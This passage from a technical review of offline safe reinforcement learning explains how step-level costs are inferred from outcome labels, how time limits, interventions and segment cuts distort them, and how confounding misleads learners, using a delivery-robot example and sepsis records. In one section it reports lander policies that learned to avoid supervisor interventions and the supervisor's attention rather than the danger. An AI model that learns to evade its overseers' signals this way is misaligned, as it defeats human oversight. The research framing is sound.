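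Chirra and colleagues prove that, given accurate feedback on every state and action, all of RLSF's errors are false alarms. A policy that meets the budget under the inferred costs therefore also meets it under the true costs. RLSF labels a safe step unsafe if the step appears more often in unsafe segments than in safe ones. Only one-step segments rule out false alarms completely, and using them would mean labelling every step by hand. Like TraCeS, RLSF gathers new episodes and labels as the policy improves.

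### Comparing groups of trajectories

*SafeMIL* also uses bags, but each bag holds whole trajectories instead of the steps of a single trajectory. It works entirely offline, from a small set of *non-preferred* trajectories, which are known to have broken the safety limits, and a larger unlabelled set of good and bad ones. A bag drawn from the non-preferred set contains only bad trajectories. If a share $\alpha$ of the unlabelled set is good, a bag of $K$ unlabelled trajectories contains at least one good one with probability $1-(1-\alpha)^K$. For $\alpha=0.1$, that is 10% for a bag of one and almost 100% for a bag of 128.

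A network gives every step a cost $\hat{c}(s,a)$ between 0 and 1, and the score of a bag is the average total cost of its trajectories:

$$\text{Score}(B)=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{\tau\in B}\sum_t\gamma^t\,\hat{c}(s_t,a_t)$$

Training pushes the score of a non-preferred bag $B_N$ above that of an unlabelled bag $B_U$ by minimising

$$-\log\frac{\exp(\text{Score}(B_N))}{\exp(\text{Score}(B_N))+\exp(\text{Score}(B_U))}$$

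The policy then imitates the unlabelled trajectories, giving less weight to those with a high predicted cost.

*OSIL*, a later method from the same researchers, compares single clips in the same way, typically five steps long. It adds a second loss that makes the network represent the steps of a clip similarly. This helps it learn from few examples, but neighbouring steps are then likely to get similar costs, which makes a mistake harder to distinguish from the harmless step beside it. OSIL then trains a value function on the inferred costs so the policy can account for later consequences.

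Suppose the robot's three crashes are the non-preferred set and the whole log is the unlabelled set. Every trip in both sets contains "go", so its cost cancels out and the comparison can't determine it. All the crashed trips contain "fast" and the skid, compared with 60% and 30% of all trips respectively. Raising the cost of either widens the gap between the two sets' scores, so both costs rise towards the maximum of 1. The cost of "slow" on the ramp falls towards 0. Comparing one-step clips instead of whole trips would also determine the cost of "go". It would fall to 0, because "go" makes up a smaller share of the steps in the crashes (a third) than in the log (10 of 23).

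These are good labels for the robot's log, but the comparison raises the cost of any step that is more common in failures than overall, however small the difference. If the robot sounded its horn on 65% of crashed trips and 60% of all trips, training would also raise the cost of sounding the horn, though more weakly.

*SafeMIL* reports tests on six DSRL tasks, with 50 non-preferred and 200 unlabelled trajectories per task. The baselines were plain imitation and three other methods that learn from the same two sets. SafeMIL's policies had the lowest costs on the three tasks with speed limits and on one of the three navigation tasks. On another navigation task, T-REX, a simpler ranking method, found a safer policy. Larger bags reduced the cost on a swimming-robot task until the improvement levelled off. On two tasks, weighting individual steps worked about as well as weighting whole trajectories,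 which suggests the step costs contain some useful information.

*OSIL* reports results nearly 2.8 times better than the best baseline's across the same six tasks. Training the policy with the true costs instead of the learned ones barely changed performance on the speed-limit tasks and improved it on one navigation task. On the other two navigation tasks, the learned costs also produced low-cost policies, but with less reward. The predicted total cost of each trajectory tracked the true total well on three tasks and partly on the others. Matching totals don't prove that the right steps received the cost, for the same reason that RCI's theorem doesn't.

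To test how mislabelling affects OSIL, the researchers replaced 20% of the non-preferred trajectories on one navigation task with ordinary ones. OSIL still did better than the baselines, but its performance declined as they raised the share of mislabelled trajectories to 50%.

A different experiment is more worrying for learning from recorded failures. Both papers define non-preferred trajectories as those with both high reward and high cost, like a trip in which the driver arrives early by running red lights. When the OSIL researchers added low-reward trajectories to the non-preferred set, none of the methods they tried learned a safe policy on either of two tasks. They point out that there are many ways to earn little reward, and that a small set can't cover them all and still contain enough examples of the dangerous behaviour. Real failures often earn little because a crash ends the trip,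 and all three of the robot's crashes earned nothing.

### Blame follows information

The table shows the cost each approach assigns to each step of a crashed trip. The scales differ, so costs should be compared only within a column.

| Step | RCI | TraCeS | Comparing whole trajectories |
|---|---|---|---|
| start, go | 0.3 | 0 | undetermined |
| ramp, fast | 0.2 | 0 | 1 |
| skid, slow | 0.5 | 7 | 1 |

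RCI measures how much a step changed the prediction of failure. The 0.3 for "go" is the robot's overall crash rate. The running prediction starts at 0, so the first step of every episode gets this score, whatever the step is. "Fast" adds only 0.2 because the prediction after "go" already accounts for the robot driving fast on 60% of its trips. If it drove fast on every trip, with the same chance of skidding, "go" would score 0.5 and "fast" would score 0. Driving fast would be just as dangerous as before, but seeing it would add no new information to the prediction.

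The skid gets the largest share for the opposite reason. The robot had no useful choice left there, but reaching the skid revealed how the risk it took on the ramp had turned out. TraCeS gives the skid an even larger share, because its factors have to fit the labels exactly and only the skid separates the crashed trips from the rest. The comparison of whole trajectories depends on how common a step is among failures, so it gives "fast" as large a share as the skid.

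In each case, the steps that help predict the outcome get the blame, whether or not the robot could have chosen differently. Similarly, a drug that doctors give mainly to dying patients would get blamed even if it does no harm, because a prescription for it is a sign that the patient is declining.

A value function corrects part of this by adding up the costs that follow each action. On the ramp, "slow" then has a lower total cost than "fast" under all three sets of costs, by 0.5 for RCI, 3.5 for TraCeS and 1.5 for the comparison. So these costs are safer to use for learning a policy than for identifying which steps were unsafe.

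### Is a stop signal enough?

Gelo and colleagues conclude that stop signals are "informationally sufficient for safe offline policy learning" and that richer labels aren't required. They also list three limitations. A log with too many unsafe trajectories may produce an overcautious policy, and one with too few safe examples may not determine a good policy. The method's costs reflect statistical associations, so they identify risky situations rather than the actions that caused the harm. The method also handles only one yes-or-no safety constraint at a time.

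The first limitation is hard to reconcile with the general claim. Suppose the robot's log had lost its four slow trips. The other six would still have accurate labels, three successes and three crashes, but the robot would be driving fast in all of them, so no way of dividing the blame could show that driving slowly is safe. Ren and Xie's worst cases, described earlier, show that outcomes can be inadequate even when coverage is good.

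The stop signals in these experiments also carried more information than most outcome labels do. Each came at the exact step where the violation occurred, unless the researchers had deliberately shifted it, and the state at that step showed the danger. By contrast, a patient's death may be recorded days after the decision that contributed to it. The experiments therefore support only the claim that stop signals can be enough when the monitor reacts promptly, the recorded state shows the danger and the log contains safe alternatives.

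## What a recorded ending means

The methods in the last three sections assume that a recording that ends in a crash contains an unsafe step, and that the steps in any other recording were probably safe. But recordings also end because time ran out, a supervisor stopped the run, a hospital closed a file or a programmer split a long log. These endings can lead the methods to mislabel both safe and unsafe steps.

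### Time limits

When an episode really ends, a value function has nothing more to add after the last step. When a time limit stops the recording, the future still exists but is missing from the log. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2018), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, give the standard correction. If a step earns reward $r$ and leads to state $s'$, the training target for its value should be

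$$y=\begin{cases}r & \text{if the episode really ends at } s'\\ r+\gamma\hat V(s') & \text{otherwise, including at a time limit}\end{cases}$$

where $\hat V(s')$ is the current estimate of what would have followed. Filling in the future with an estimate is known as *bootstrapping*. The common mistake is to use the first line at a time limit too, which puts a 0 in place of everything the recording missed.

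Suppose the delivery robot's recorder stops early on two of the ten trips. It cuts off one slow trip as the robot reaches the ramp, and one trip that ends in a crash as the robot enters the skid. To turn values into risks, we score a crash as 1 and everything else as 0, with no discounting, and set each state's value to the lowest risk among its recorded actions. The table shows the risks under three ways of handling the two cuts.

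| Value entered at a cut | start, go | ramp, fast |
|---|---|---|
| 0, as if the trip had ended safely | 0 | 0.33 |
| 1, as if the trip had failed | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Estimated risk of the state reached | 0 | 0.5 |

Treating the cuts as safe endings leaves one of the three skids uncounted, so "fast" appears to fail on two trips in six. Treating them as failures gives the right answer for "fast" but wrongly counts a failure after "go". Bootstrapping gets both right, because the other trips show what happens on the ramp and in the skid.

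The correction therefore depends on other trips that continued from the same state. If the recorder had cut off all three skidding trips at the same point, the log would contain nothing about what happens in a skid, and the estimate would depend on the table's starting values. Pardo and colleagues note that bootstrapping needs reliable predictions and suggest getting them through exploration and varied starting states, but someone with a fixed log can't add either.

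Bootstrapping also can't help methods that copy a trip's outcome onto every step, because a cut-off trip has no outcome to copy. Leaving these trips out of training avoids labelling them wrongly, but it makes the remaining steps look riskier, because the trips that reach a time limit without failing are often the safest in the log.

Reaching the time limit without a failure is also weak evidence that the behaviour was safe. Pardo and colleagues trained a simulated hopping robot on 300-step episodes and gave it the remaining time as an input. It learned to hop forward efficiently, then throw itself forward just before the end to gain some extra distance. It would have fallen if the simulation had continued, but a log of these episodes could show 300 steps without a fall every time.

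That dive is the right behaviour if the task ends at step 300. If the limit only exists to keep training episodes short, the robot should learn to keep going. With bootstrapping, a robot trained on 200-step episodes learned to hop for at least a million steps, or about two hours. These robots learned online, but the same choice of target arises with a fixed log, so whoever trains on the log has to know which kind of time limit it contains.

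### Interventions

If a supervisor stops a robot just before an impact, the final state shows no damage, and a rule that checks that state for a crash would label the whole episode safe. The more reliably the supervisor prevents crashes, the greater the number of dangerous steps this rule would mislabel. If someone pressed the stop button every time the delivery robot entered the skid, the log would contain no crashes, and driving fast on the ramp would look as safe as driving slowly.

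Gelo and colleagues instead count the stop itself as the failure. This works well for the delivery robot because the stop comes immediately after "fast", so even a rule that marks only the last step would mark the right one.

How the learner treats the ending still matters. Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026), in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, fine-tuned policies for a simulated lunar lander using a method that penalises stops while keeping the new policy close to the old one. In one experiment they set the penalty to zero, so the only incentive to change came from marking each stop as a termination. The policy learned to avoid stops, and its success rate collapsed. They conclude that early termination alone is enough to make a policy avoid interventions "at all costs".

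The reason is the same missing future as before. Suppose that continuing from the state $s'$ would be worth 20, with a discount factor of 0.99, and that a stop carries a penalty of 1. A step with no stop then has a target of $0.99\times20=19.8$. If the learner treats a stop as a termination, the target is −1, so a penalty that was supposed to be 1 has become 20.8. Setting the penalty to zero barely helps, because the stop still costs 19.8. Pronovost and colleagues instead treat the stop as a truncation, with the target

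$$y=-e+\gamma\hat V(s')$$

where $e$ is 1 if the supervisor stopped the episode and 0 otherwise. This gives 18.8, which is 1 less than for a step with no stop, as intended.

In a fixed log, this correction has the same weakness as it does for time limits. If the supervisor always stops the robot at the skid, no recorded trip shows what would have happened next, so $\hat V(\text{skid})$ is a guess and the penalty $e$ is the only sign of danger in the data.

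A safety system that learns to avoid every stop can end up avoiding the supervisor's attention instead of the danger. In another lander experiment, the simulated supervisor intervened only when the craft descended too fast near the ground. An earlier method, RLIF, learns only to avoid interventions, and it avoided the ground altogether. The new method, RIFT, learns to avoid interventions while also favouring the original policy's actions, and it learned to land.

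An episode without a stop may still be unsafe, because the supervisor stops only the behaviour it is watching for. When the supervisor's rule covered only horizontal movement, some RIFT policies crashed into the ground, which the rule didn't forbid.

Real supervisors also react late and sometimes stop a robot for no good reason. Pronovost and colleagues tested both, again on the lander. RLIF succeeded 62% of the time with no delay, but only 2% when the stop came 64 steps after the mistake. RIFT stayed at about 99%, presumably because the original policy already contained much of the information needed for landing.

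Unnecessary stops did more harm than missed ones. When the supervisor had a 99% chance of ignoring each step that called for a stop, RIFT still succeeded 95% of the time. When a full-length episode had a 99% chance of an unnecessary stop, RIFT's success rate fell to 61%. A missed stop only weakens the penalty, and the supervisor may get another chance at the next step. An unnecessary stop also hides what would have happened afterwards, although in these tests the policy could collect new episodes to make up for some of the lost data. All the supervisors were simulated, so these experiments don't show how well the method works with human supervisors.

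### Death and discharge in the sepsis records

Fatemi and colleagues' work on dead-ends among sepsis patients depends on a similar choice. They treat the final observation in each patient's trajectory as a terminal state. For a patient who didn't survive, "death" means the last recorded point, which they say may come hours or days before biological death. "Death" also covers cases in which staff disconnected life support or the patient asked for treatment to stop.

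The outcome label is still correct, since these patients did die, but its timing can be wrong. The reward of −1 goes to the last recorded treatment, even if other things happened to the patient between that treatment and death. In the results given earlier, a flag "four hours before the end" came four hours before the end of the record, possibly days before the patient died. The warning may have come earlier than it appears, but the networks may also have learned nothing about the final decline.

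Training gives these last steps extra weight, even though their timing is the least certain. To offset the small number of deaths, Fatemi and colleagues build each batch of 64 steps from 62 ordinary steps and two final steps from patients who died. If similar patients had mixed outcomes after the same treatment, this extra sampling pushes the estimated risk above the recorded failure rate.

Withdrawn care is a harder problem, because the ending depends on a decision as well as on the patient's condition. Suppose two patients are in the same state and their doctors expect both to die. The doctors withdraw life support from one, who dies, and continue treating the other, who recovers. The recovery shows that the state was not a dead-end. But if the doctors withdraw support from every patient in that state, every record will end in death, and the state will look like a dead-end even if treatment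 could have worked.

The clinical notes that Fatemi and colleagues cite in support of dead-ends are inconclusive. A discussion of moving a patient to "comfort measures only" shows that the staff expected death, but it may also mark the point at which they stopped trying to prevent it. Treating the withdrawal of care as a truncation would avoid counting that decision as a failure, but bootstrapping would then require records of similar patients whose care continued.

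Discharge creates the opposite error, because Fatemi and colleagues count leaving intensive care as recovery. Every treatment before discharge then counts as leading to a good outcome, even if the patient gets worse on an ordinary ward, returns to intensive care or dies at home after the trajectory ends. A premature discharge therefore looks like a success. The method also couldn't identify the discharge decision as unsafe, because discharge isn't one of its 25 actions.

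This also weakens Irpan and colleagues' argument that every step in a successful episode must have been feasible. The argument is sound when "success" means that a robot picked up an object, but when "success" means that a patient left the unit alive, the argument shows only that the patient could leave alive, not that they could recover.

If a patient stayed longer than the 72-hour maximum, the last step in the trajectory is just where the researchers cut off the data.

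### Cutting episodes into segments

Engineers often split long recordings to fit them into storage or to train a network on short windows. A segment that stops in the middle of an episode has no outcome of its own. Giving it the outcome of the whole episode causes the same errors as copied labels. *OSIL*, for example, counts a five-step clip from a bad trajectory as bad even if the trouble came much later. Judging the segment by its last state can instead miss unsafe behaviour. A clip of the robot driving fast down the ramp would be judged safe because it ends before the crash.

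*SegBench-GC* (Shams, 2026) measures how much false endings can harm learning. The learners used recorded data to learn to reach given goals, and they estimated values by summing rewards over several recorded steps before bootstrapping. Shams inserted artificial cuts at about 3.5% of the eligible steps without changing the recorded data. The table shows how often the policies reached their goals.

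| Handling of the cuts | Maze | Puzzle, with a different learner |
|---|---|---|
| No cuts | 50.5% | 47.2% |
| Cuts, with bootstrapping | 39.1% | 58.5% |
| Cuts treated as real endings | 19.1% | 0.27% |

Treating the cuts as endings left the puzzle policy barely working and more than halved the success rate in the maze. The results also depended on where the cuts fell. With three random sets of 35,000 cuts in the maze, average success was 4.8%, 20.5% and 31.9%. Bootstrapping gave much steadier results, from 35.5% to 42.3%, though it didn't fully restore performance. Its apparent advantage over uncut data in the puzzle is probably noise, since there were only three training runs, with scores ranging from 43% to 80%.

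False endings did harm in the maze because they looked too good. The learner received negative rewards until it reached the goal. If each step gives a reward of −1 and the goal is forty steps away, a recording cut after three steps seems to give a total of −3 instead of −40. False endings had the opposite effect in the lunar lander, where the future rewards they cut off were positive overall, so they looked much worse than they were.

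The dead-end methods give a reward of −1 for a failure and 0 for everything else, so their values are never positive. Treating a cutoff in the recording as a real ending therefore makes the steps before it look safer than they are. Depending on the reward, the same error could make a policy too cautious or reckless.

Shams tested only two learners, on tasks that involved reaching goals rather than avoiding harm. A learner that bootstraps after every step was unaffected because it never used the information about cuts.

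Some cuts lose information that bootstrapping can't restore. Nidadala and Guthi (2026), in *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, study learners that see only segments of $H$ steps. In their first example, a choice at the start decides the outcome, but the segments begin after that choice and end before its effect appears. Suppose the delivery robot can fasten its load or leave it loose, and a loose load falls off only at the end of the trip. Segments from the middle would look the same either way, so no number of them could show that fastening the load matters.

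In the second example, a tempting action earns 1 each time, but taking it once leads to a penalty of $M$ at the end. With $H=10$ and $M=100$, a policy that always takes the tempting action seems to earn 11 but really earns −89. A patient policy earns 0. The third example is like the first, except that the learner's internal representation merges two chains of states, so the learner can't tell them apart.

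Nidadala and Guthi call a problem *H-sufficient* if every policy that produces the same segments as the best policy also earns the same total reward. They say all three examples violate this condition, but the second seems to satisfy it as written, because its segments show whether a policy took the tempting action. The learner goes wrong there because it adds up rewards only within a segment. So even when segments contain enough information to tell good policies from bad ones, a learner can rank them in the wrong order.

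These results apply only to learners that use nothing beyond the segments. Shams kept the steps in order and stored the state after each cut, so bootstrapping could repair much of the damage. Even if the robot's log were cut into single steps, a value function could still connect "fast" to the crash, because one step ends in the skid and another starts from it.

### Learning to avoid failure from missing endings

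The lack of data after a recorded ending can sometimes help a policy avoid failure. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) trained about 16,000 policies and found that many learned to avoid failure even when the rewards were wrong. They replaced the true rewards with zeros, random numbers or the negatives of the true rewards, which penalise a robot for doing its task well.

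The table gives the average number of steps that simulated walking and hopping robots stayed upright, out of a maximum of 1,000. ATAC is an offline algorithm with a mathematical guarantee of pessimism.

| Data and algorithm | Behaviour in the data | True reward | Zero reward | Reversed reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium-skill data, ATAC | 457 | 808 | 1,000 | 998 |
| Hopper, random actions, ATAC | 22 | 79 | 714 | 959 |
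| Walker, medium-skill data, ATAC | 840 | 977 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Walker, medium-skill data, conservative Q-learning | 840 | 991 | 105 | 322 |

Li and colleagues explain this by combining pessimism with the way the recordings end. If the recordings stop when a robot is about to fall, then falling means leaving the data, which a pessimistic learner avoids, and the only way to stay inside it for long is to remain upright. They call this tendency a *survival instinct*. In effect, the algorithm solves the problem

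$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\,\tilde r(s_t,a_t)\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\,\mathbb{1}[(s_t,a_t)\notin\mathcal D]\Big]\le 0$$

where $\tilde r$ is the possibly wrong reward and $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 whenever the policy takes a step that the data $\mathcal D$ doesn't cover. This is a constrained Markov decision process like the one in the first section, but nobody had to supply its cost function.

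Suppose we take the delivery robot's log, delete the three steps that ended in a crash, set every reward to 0 and give every unrecorded action a value of −1. The log now contains no action at the skid, so the skid is worth −1. "Fast" on the ramp is then worth −0.5, "slow" and "go" are worth 0, and "shortcut" is worth −1. These are the same as the dead-end values from the earlier section, although the remaining data contains no crash and no safety label.

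If the crash steps stay in the log as ordinary endings, however, the skid is worth 0 and the learner has no reason to avoid it. Li and colleagues had the same problem with falls in the hopper and walker datasets. When the data include a fall followed by a termination, the learner can stay within the data by falling, so they deleted the falls before training with wrong rewards. On the random hopper data with the true reward, this deletion alone increased the time ATAC stayed upright from 79 steps to 567.

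The experiments therefore used some safety information. Someone had to know which endings were falls, and an outcome label provides that same information. The researchers also chose how pessimistic each algorithm should be by trying its policies in the simulator and measuring their true scores, which a hospital couldn't do.

Li and colleagues prove that a pessimistic learner trained on a wrong reward can do nearly as well as the best policy, but only under three conditions. The data must cover what the best policy would do, the learner must be pessimistic enough, and every policy that stays within the data and does well on the wrong reward must also do well on the true one. They call the last condition *positive data bias*. It often holds when failed episodes are short and successful ones are long. In one of their small grid worlds, recordings stopped early if the player touched lava, and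 a pessimistic learner reached the goal with all three wrong rewards they tried. Plain imitation failed because copying recorded actions can lead to places where the recording soon stops.

If the only aim is to stay out of unsafe states, explicit step labels are unnecessary in principle, as long as the data contain only safe states and at least one safe policy can stay within the data. Li and colleagues tried this on 16 tasks from a safety benchmark by deleting every step with a cost and running ordinary offline algorithms on the rest. One of these, ATAC, stayed within the cost limit on nine tasks, compared with seven for the best specialised safety algorithm on each task. But on the four tasks that involved moving in a circle, its costs were about three to six times the limit. The experiment also still needed a cost label for every step to identify which steps to delete.

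The approach fails when the endings give no information about failure. Every episode of HalfCheetah, the simulated running robot, lasts 1,000 steps, however badly it runs. On most of its datasets, policies trained with wrong rewards did no better than imitation. More varied data can also hurt performance, because it offers more ways to stay within the data without doing the task. On a mixed hopper dataset, ATAC trained with the reversed reward still stayed upright for 910 steps on average, but it scored only 48.1, compared with 101.5 with the true reward.

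Recordings cut short for harmless reasons can also mislead a pessimistic learner. If the delivery robot's recorder ran out of memory halfway down the ramp on every slow trip, driving slowly would lead to states the data doesn't cover, just as a crash does. The learner could not distinguish the two and might prefer to drive fast. So the method still requires someone to know why the recordings stopped.

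Three years later, Pronovost and colleagues' zero-penalty experiment showed that episode endings can also have an unwanted effect on a policy. Their lander avoided stops to keep its future rewards rather than to stay within a fixed dataset, but in both cases the policy changed because of where the episodes ended, without any reward for avoiding failure.

This makes it harder to judge whether safety labels work. A method tested on the hopper data may look good because of its labels or because the episodes already stop at a fall. To separate the two effects, Li and colleagues recommend training each offline algorithm with wrong rewards as well as true ones. The same test would be useful for learned safety labels. If a policy trained with every label set to zero is just as safe as the original, the labels didn't make the original safe.

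## Whether the labelled action caused the failure

The step labels can be wrong even when every ending is labelled correctly. The methods described so far treat an action as dangerous if failure often followed it in the log. That inference can fail if an unrecorded factor, called a *confounder*, influenced both the choice of action and the outcome.

An action can predict failure without causing it. Even an action that does cause failures can be the best one available. Recorded outcomes directly show only whether an action predicts failure, but a system that chooses actions needs information about whether a different action would have done better.

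### Unrecorded ice

Suppose a human operator drives a delivery robot down a slope 200 times. The operator can see ice and usually slows down for it, but the log records only the speed and the outcome.

| Surface | Slow | Fast |
|---|---|---|
| Ice | 32 crashes in 80 runs (40%) | 12 crashes in 20 runs (60%) |
| Dry | 1 crash in 20 runs (5%) | 8 crashes in 80 runs (10%) |
| Both together, as in the log | 33 crashes in 100 runs (33%) | 20 crashes in 100 runs (20%) |

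Slow driving is safer on both ice and dry ground, but it has the higher crash rate overall because 80 of the 100 slow runs were on ice. Copying outcomes onto steps gives "slow" a risk of 0.33 and "fast" a risk of 0.20. The dead-end values, −0.33 for "slow" and −0.20 for "fast", also wrongly rank slow driving as riskier.

da Costa Cunha, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning*, set out the difference between observing an action and choosing it. For an action $a$ and a hidden factor $u$, here the surface, the two crash rates are

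$$P(\text{crash}\,|\,a)=\sum_u P(\text{crash}\,|\,a,u)\,P(u\,|\,a)$$

$$P(\text{crash}\,|\,\mathrm{do}(a))=\sum_u P(\text{crash}\,|\,a,u)\,P(u)$$

where $\mathrm{do}(a)$ means that someone sets the action without regard to the surface. For slow driving, the observed rate is $0.8\times0.40+0.2\times0.05=0.33$. Half of all runs were on ice, so the rate if the robot always drove slowly would be $0.5\times0.40+0.5\times0.05=0.225$. For fast driving it would be 0.35.

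A policy trained on this log would always drive fast and crash on 35% of runs. The operator crashed on 26.5%, so the policy would be worse than the behaviour it was supposed to improve on.

Whether driving slowly on ice causes crashes depends on the alternative. If the robot could wait safely for the ice to melt, driving slowly would cause crashes that waiting would avoid, though fewer than driving fast would. If the robot can't wait, driving slowly is the best available action despite its 40% crash rate.

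Determining whether a different action would have prevented a particular crash is even harder. *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal* (Schulte and Poupart, 2024) distinguishes asking "What if I had done something else?" from asking it after seeing a failure, which it calls a hindsight query. Success and failure rates can't answer hindsight queries, even when there are no hidden variables. On ice, for example, 40% of slow runs crashed and 40% of fast runs were safe. Given only these rates, driving fast could have prevented all 32 slow crashes or none of them.

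More data wouldn't help, since 200 million similar runs would give the same percentages. Pessimism wouldn't help either, because the log contains 100 runs at each speed, so conservative Q-learning would lower both values equally and "fast" would still have the higher value. *Confounding Robust Continuous Control via Automatic Reward Shaping* (2026) reports that conservative Q-learning's values fail under hidden confounding, and that adding good offline data doesn't fix the problem.

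Confounding disappears if the learner can see everything the recorded choices were based on. Schulte and Poupart show that recorded frequencies then match the effects of choosing each action. Policies trained in a simulator usually act on the same state the log records, so good results on benchmarks such as DSRL are weak evidence of how a method would cope with confounding.

### Sicker patients receive stronger treatment

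Doctors behave much like the robot's operator. In an example from da Costa Cunha and colleagues, experienced doctors treat patients aggressively when they sense a severe underlying condition. Severely ill patients do worse than others whatever the treatment, so aggressive treatment is correlated with bad outcomes in the records even if it helps. This could also explain the rising doses in the dead-end sepsis study.

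Doctors notice things that never enter the records. *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* (Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues, 2020) mentions a patient's appearance, bedside conversations and unrecorded illnesses. Undiagnosed heart failure, for instance, can delay a diagnosis of sepsis and therefore the first antibiotics. If patients with heart failure are also more likely to die, the delay will look more harmful than it is.

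Small biases can add up over a long treatment. Namkoong and colleagues construct an example in which the actions have no effect. Suppose half of patients will survive whatever happens, and doctors can partly sense which ones. At each of ten steps, they give a useless drug to 59% of the patients who will survive and 41% of those who won't. Among patients who received the drug all ten times, 97% survive, compared with 3% of those who never received it. The example has no recorded states, so the log contains nothing else that could help identify who was going to survive, though real records usually would.

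### When wide time bins reverse the order

Researchers can also create confounding when they prepare the data. Hospital measurements arrive at irregular times, so sepsis studies usually average them over fixed windows. *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Sun and Tang, 2025) lists 13 such studies, 10 of which used only four-hour windows.

Suppose a patient's blood pressure is normal until 8:30 and then drops. At 9:30 a doctor gives a vasopressor, and the pressure slowly recovers. In the layout Sun and Tang use, the state comes from one window, the treatment from the next, and the following state averages the measurements from the same window as the treatment. With four-hour windows, the log contains normal pressure (4:00 to 8:00), a vasopressor (8:00 to 12:00) and low pressure (8:00 to 12:00), so the drug appears to come before the drop that prompted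 it. With one-hour windows, the drop falls in an earlier window than the drug, so the log shows them in the correct order.

Schulam and Saria (2018), in *Discretizing Logged Interaction Data Biases Learning for Decision-Making*, simulated data in which low measurements made an action more likely. When they averaged the measurements over windows of 20 or 25 time steps, the action's estimated effect had the wrong sign. A model that kept the exact times recovered the right effect. When the actions didn't depend on the measurements, all the models were accurate, even those with the widest windows. Averaging biased the estimate because it discarded information that had guided the choice of action.

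Sun and Tang tested windows of one, two, four and eight hours on real records of 18,377 intensive-care stays from MIMIC-III, 5.9% of which ended in death. They kept the same patients and the same training-test split for every window length, and scaled the fluid dose levels to the length of the window. For each window length, they trained policies with an offline algorithm that avoids treatments doctors rarely gave, then estimated each policy's survival rate on test data prepared with all four window lengths.

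The table gives the estimated survival percentages for the more stable of their two training set-ups. The doctors' own figure was 94.1%.

| Window in the test data | 1-hour policy | 2-hour policy | 4-hour policy | 8-hour policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 95.8 | 96.3 | 97.6 | 93.3 |
| 2 hours | 93.5 | 95.2 | 91.4 | 91.8 |
| 4 hours | 94.9 | 94.9 | 94.9 | 94.4 |
| 8 hours | 94.1 | 94.1 | 92.7 | 94.1 |

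Sun and Tang conclude that the one-hour and two-hour policies were the most stable and performed best overall. The evidence for this is fairly weak because the confidence intervals overlap widely. On the one-hour test data, the estimates for three of the policies were only as informative as data from about 50 patients. The 97.6% figure was only as informative as data from about 26 patients.

The estimates are also reliable only if the records contain everything that influenced both treatment and survival. A policy that learned a reversed order of events could therefore still score well. The experiment shows that window length affects the learned policy, but it can't show which policy reflects the true causes.

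### Recording the missing factor

The most direct remedy is to record what the operator saw, which here is the surface. The 22.5% and 35% above can then be computed from the log by weighting the failure rate on each surface by how common that surface is. This works if no other hidden factor matters and the log contains both speeds on both surfaces. If the operator had never driven fast on ice, the log would have no data for estimating how often that leads to failure.

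The recorded history sometimes contains part of the missing information. *Confounding-Robust Fitted-Q-Iteration under Observed Markovian Marginals* (Bruns-Smith and Zhou, 2023) simulated a patient with a hidden condition that persisted from step to step. A moderate treatment was worth 0 over the episode and an aggressive one −2.5, but doctors gave the aggressive one mainly when it would help, so it looked better in the data. Ordinary value learning produced a policy worth −2.34. Adding the previous health measurement to the state improved this only to −2.19, because that measurement carried little information about the hidden condition.

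### Proxies and instruments

If nobody recorded the ice, the log may still contain a *proxy*, an imperfect sign of the hidden factor, such as the air temperature. An *instrument* is something that changes the action, is unrelated to the hidden factor, and affects the outcome only through the action.

Suppose the robot's owner sends the operator a reminder to drive slowly on randomly chosen days. On those days, the share of slow runs rises by 20 percentage points on each surface, from 80% to 100% on ice and from 20% to 40% on dry ground. The overall crash rate falls from 26.5% to 24%. Dividing the 2.5-point fall by the 20-point change gives 12.5 points, which is the difference between 35% and 22.5%. This calculation doesn't require knowing the surface, but it would give a wrong answer if the owner sent reminders mainly in cold weather, or if the reminder also made the operator steer more carefully.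 If the reminder changed behaviour more on one surface than the other, the result would mostly reflect the effect of driving slowly on that surface.

*Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (Liao, Ren and Yang, 2026) combines instruments and proxies from several datasets that may each lack something the others contain. Its proofs need *completeness* conditions, which roughly mean that the proxies vary enough with the hidden factor to tell its effects apart. If the hidden factor were ice, a thermometer that reads the same on icy and dry days would not meet these conditions. Bruns-Smith and Zhou object that nobody can verify such conditions from the data.

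da Costa Cunha and colleagues report that their own proxy-based method earned 65% higher reward under confounding. They designed the test environments themselves, which makes it much easier to ensure that a good proxy exists than it would be in a hospital.

### Limiting the hidden factor's influence

*Sensitivity analysis* assumes a limit on how strongly the hidden factor influenced the choice of action, then works out the best and worst cases that fit the log, without trying to recover the factor itself. *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) credits the idea to Cornfield and colleagues (1959).

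Kausik, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Offline Policy Evaluation and Optimization under Confounding*, write the limit as a number $\Gamma\ge1$:

$$\frac{1}{\Gamma}\ \le\ \frac{\pi_b(a|s,u)}{1-\pi_b(a|s,u)}\bigg/\frac{\pi_b(a|s)}{1-\pi_b(a|s)}\ \le\ \Gamma$$

where $\pi_b$ is the behaviour policy. The operator's odds of driving slowly were 1 to 1 overall, 4 to 1 on ice and 1 to 4 on dry ground, so $\Gamma=4$. If the hidden factor had no influence on the choice, $\Gamma$ would be 1.

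This limit allows each recorded run to count for between 0.625 and 2.5 runs, as long as the average weight for each speed stays at 1. Giving crashes the least and the most weight allowed shows that the crash rate must be between 21% and 58% for always driving slowly, and between 12.5% and 50% for always driving fast. Both ranges contain the true rate, but they overlap, so an analyst can't tell from the log which speed is safer. An analyst who assumed a $\Gamma$ below 1.65 would get ranges that don't overlap and would wrongly conclude that fast driving is safer.

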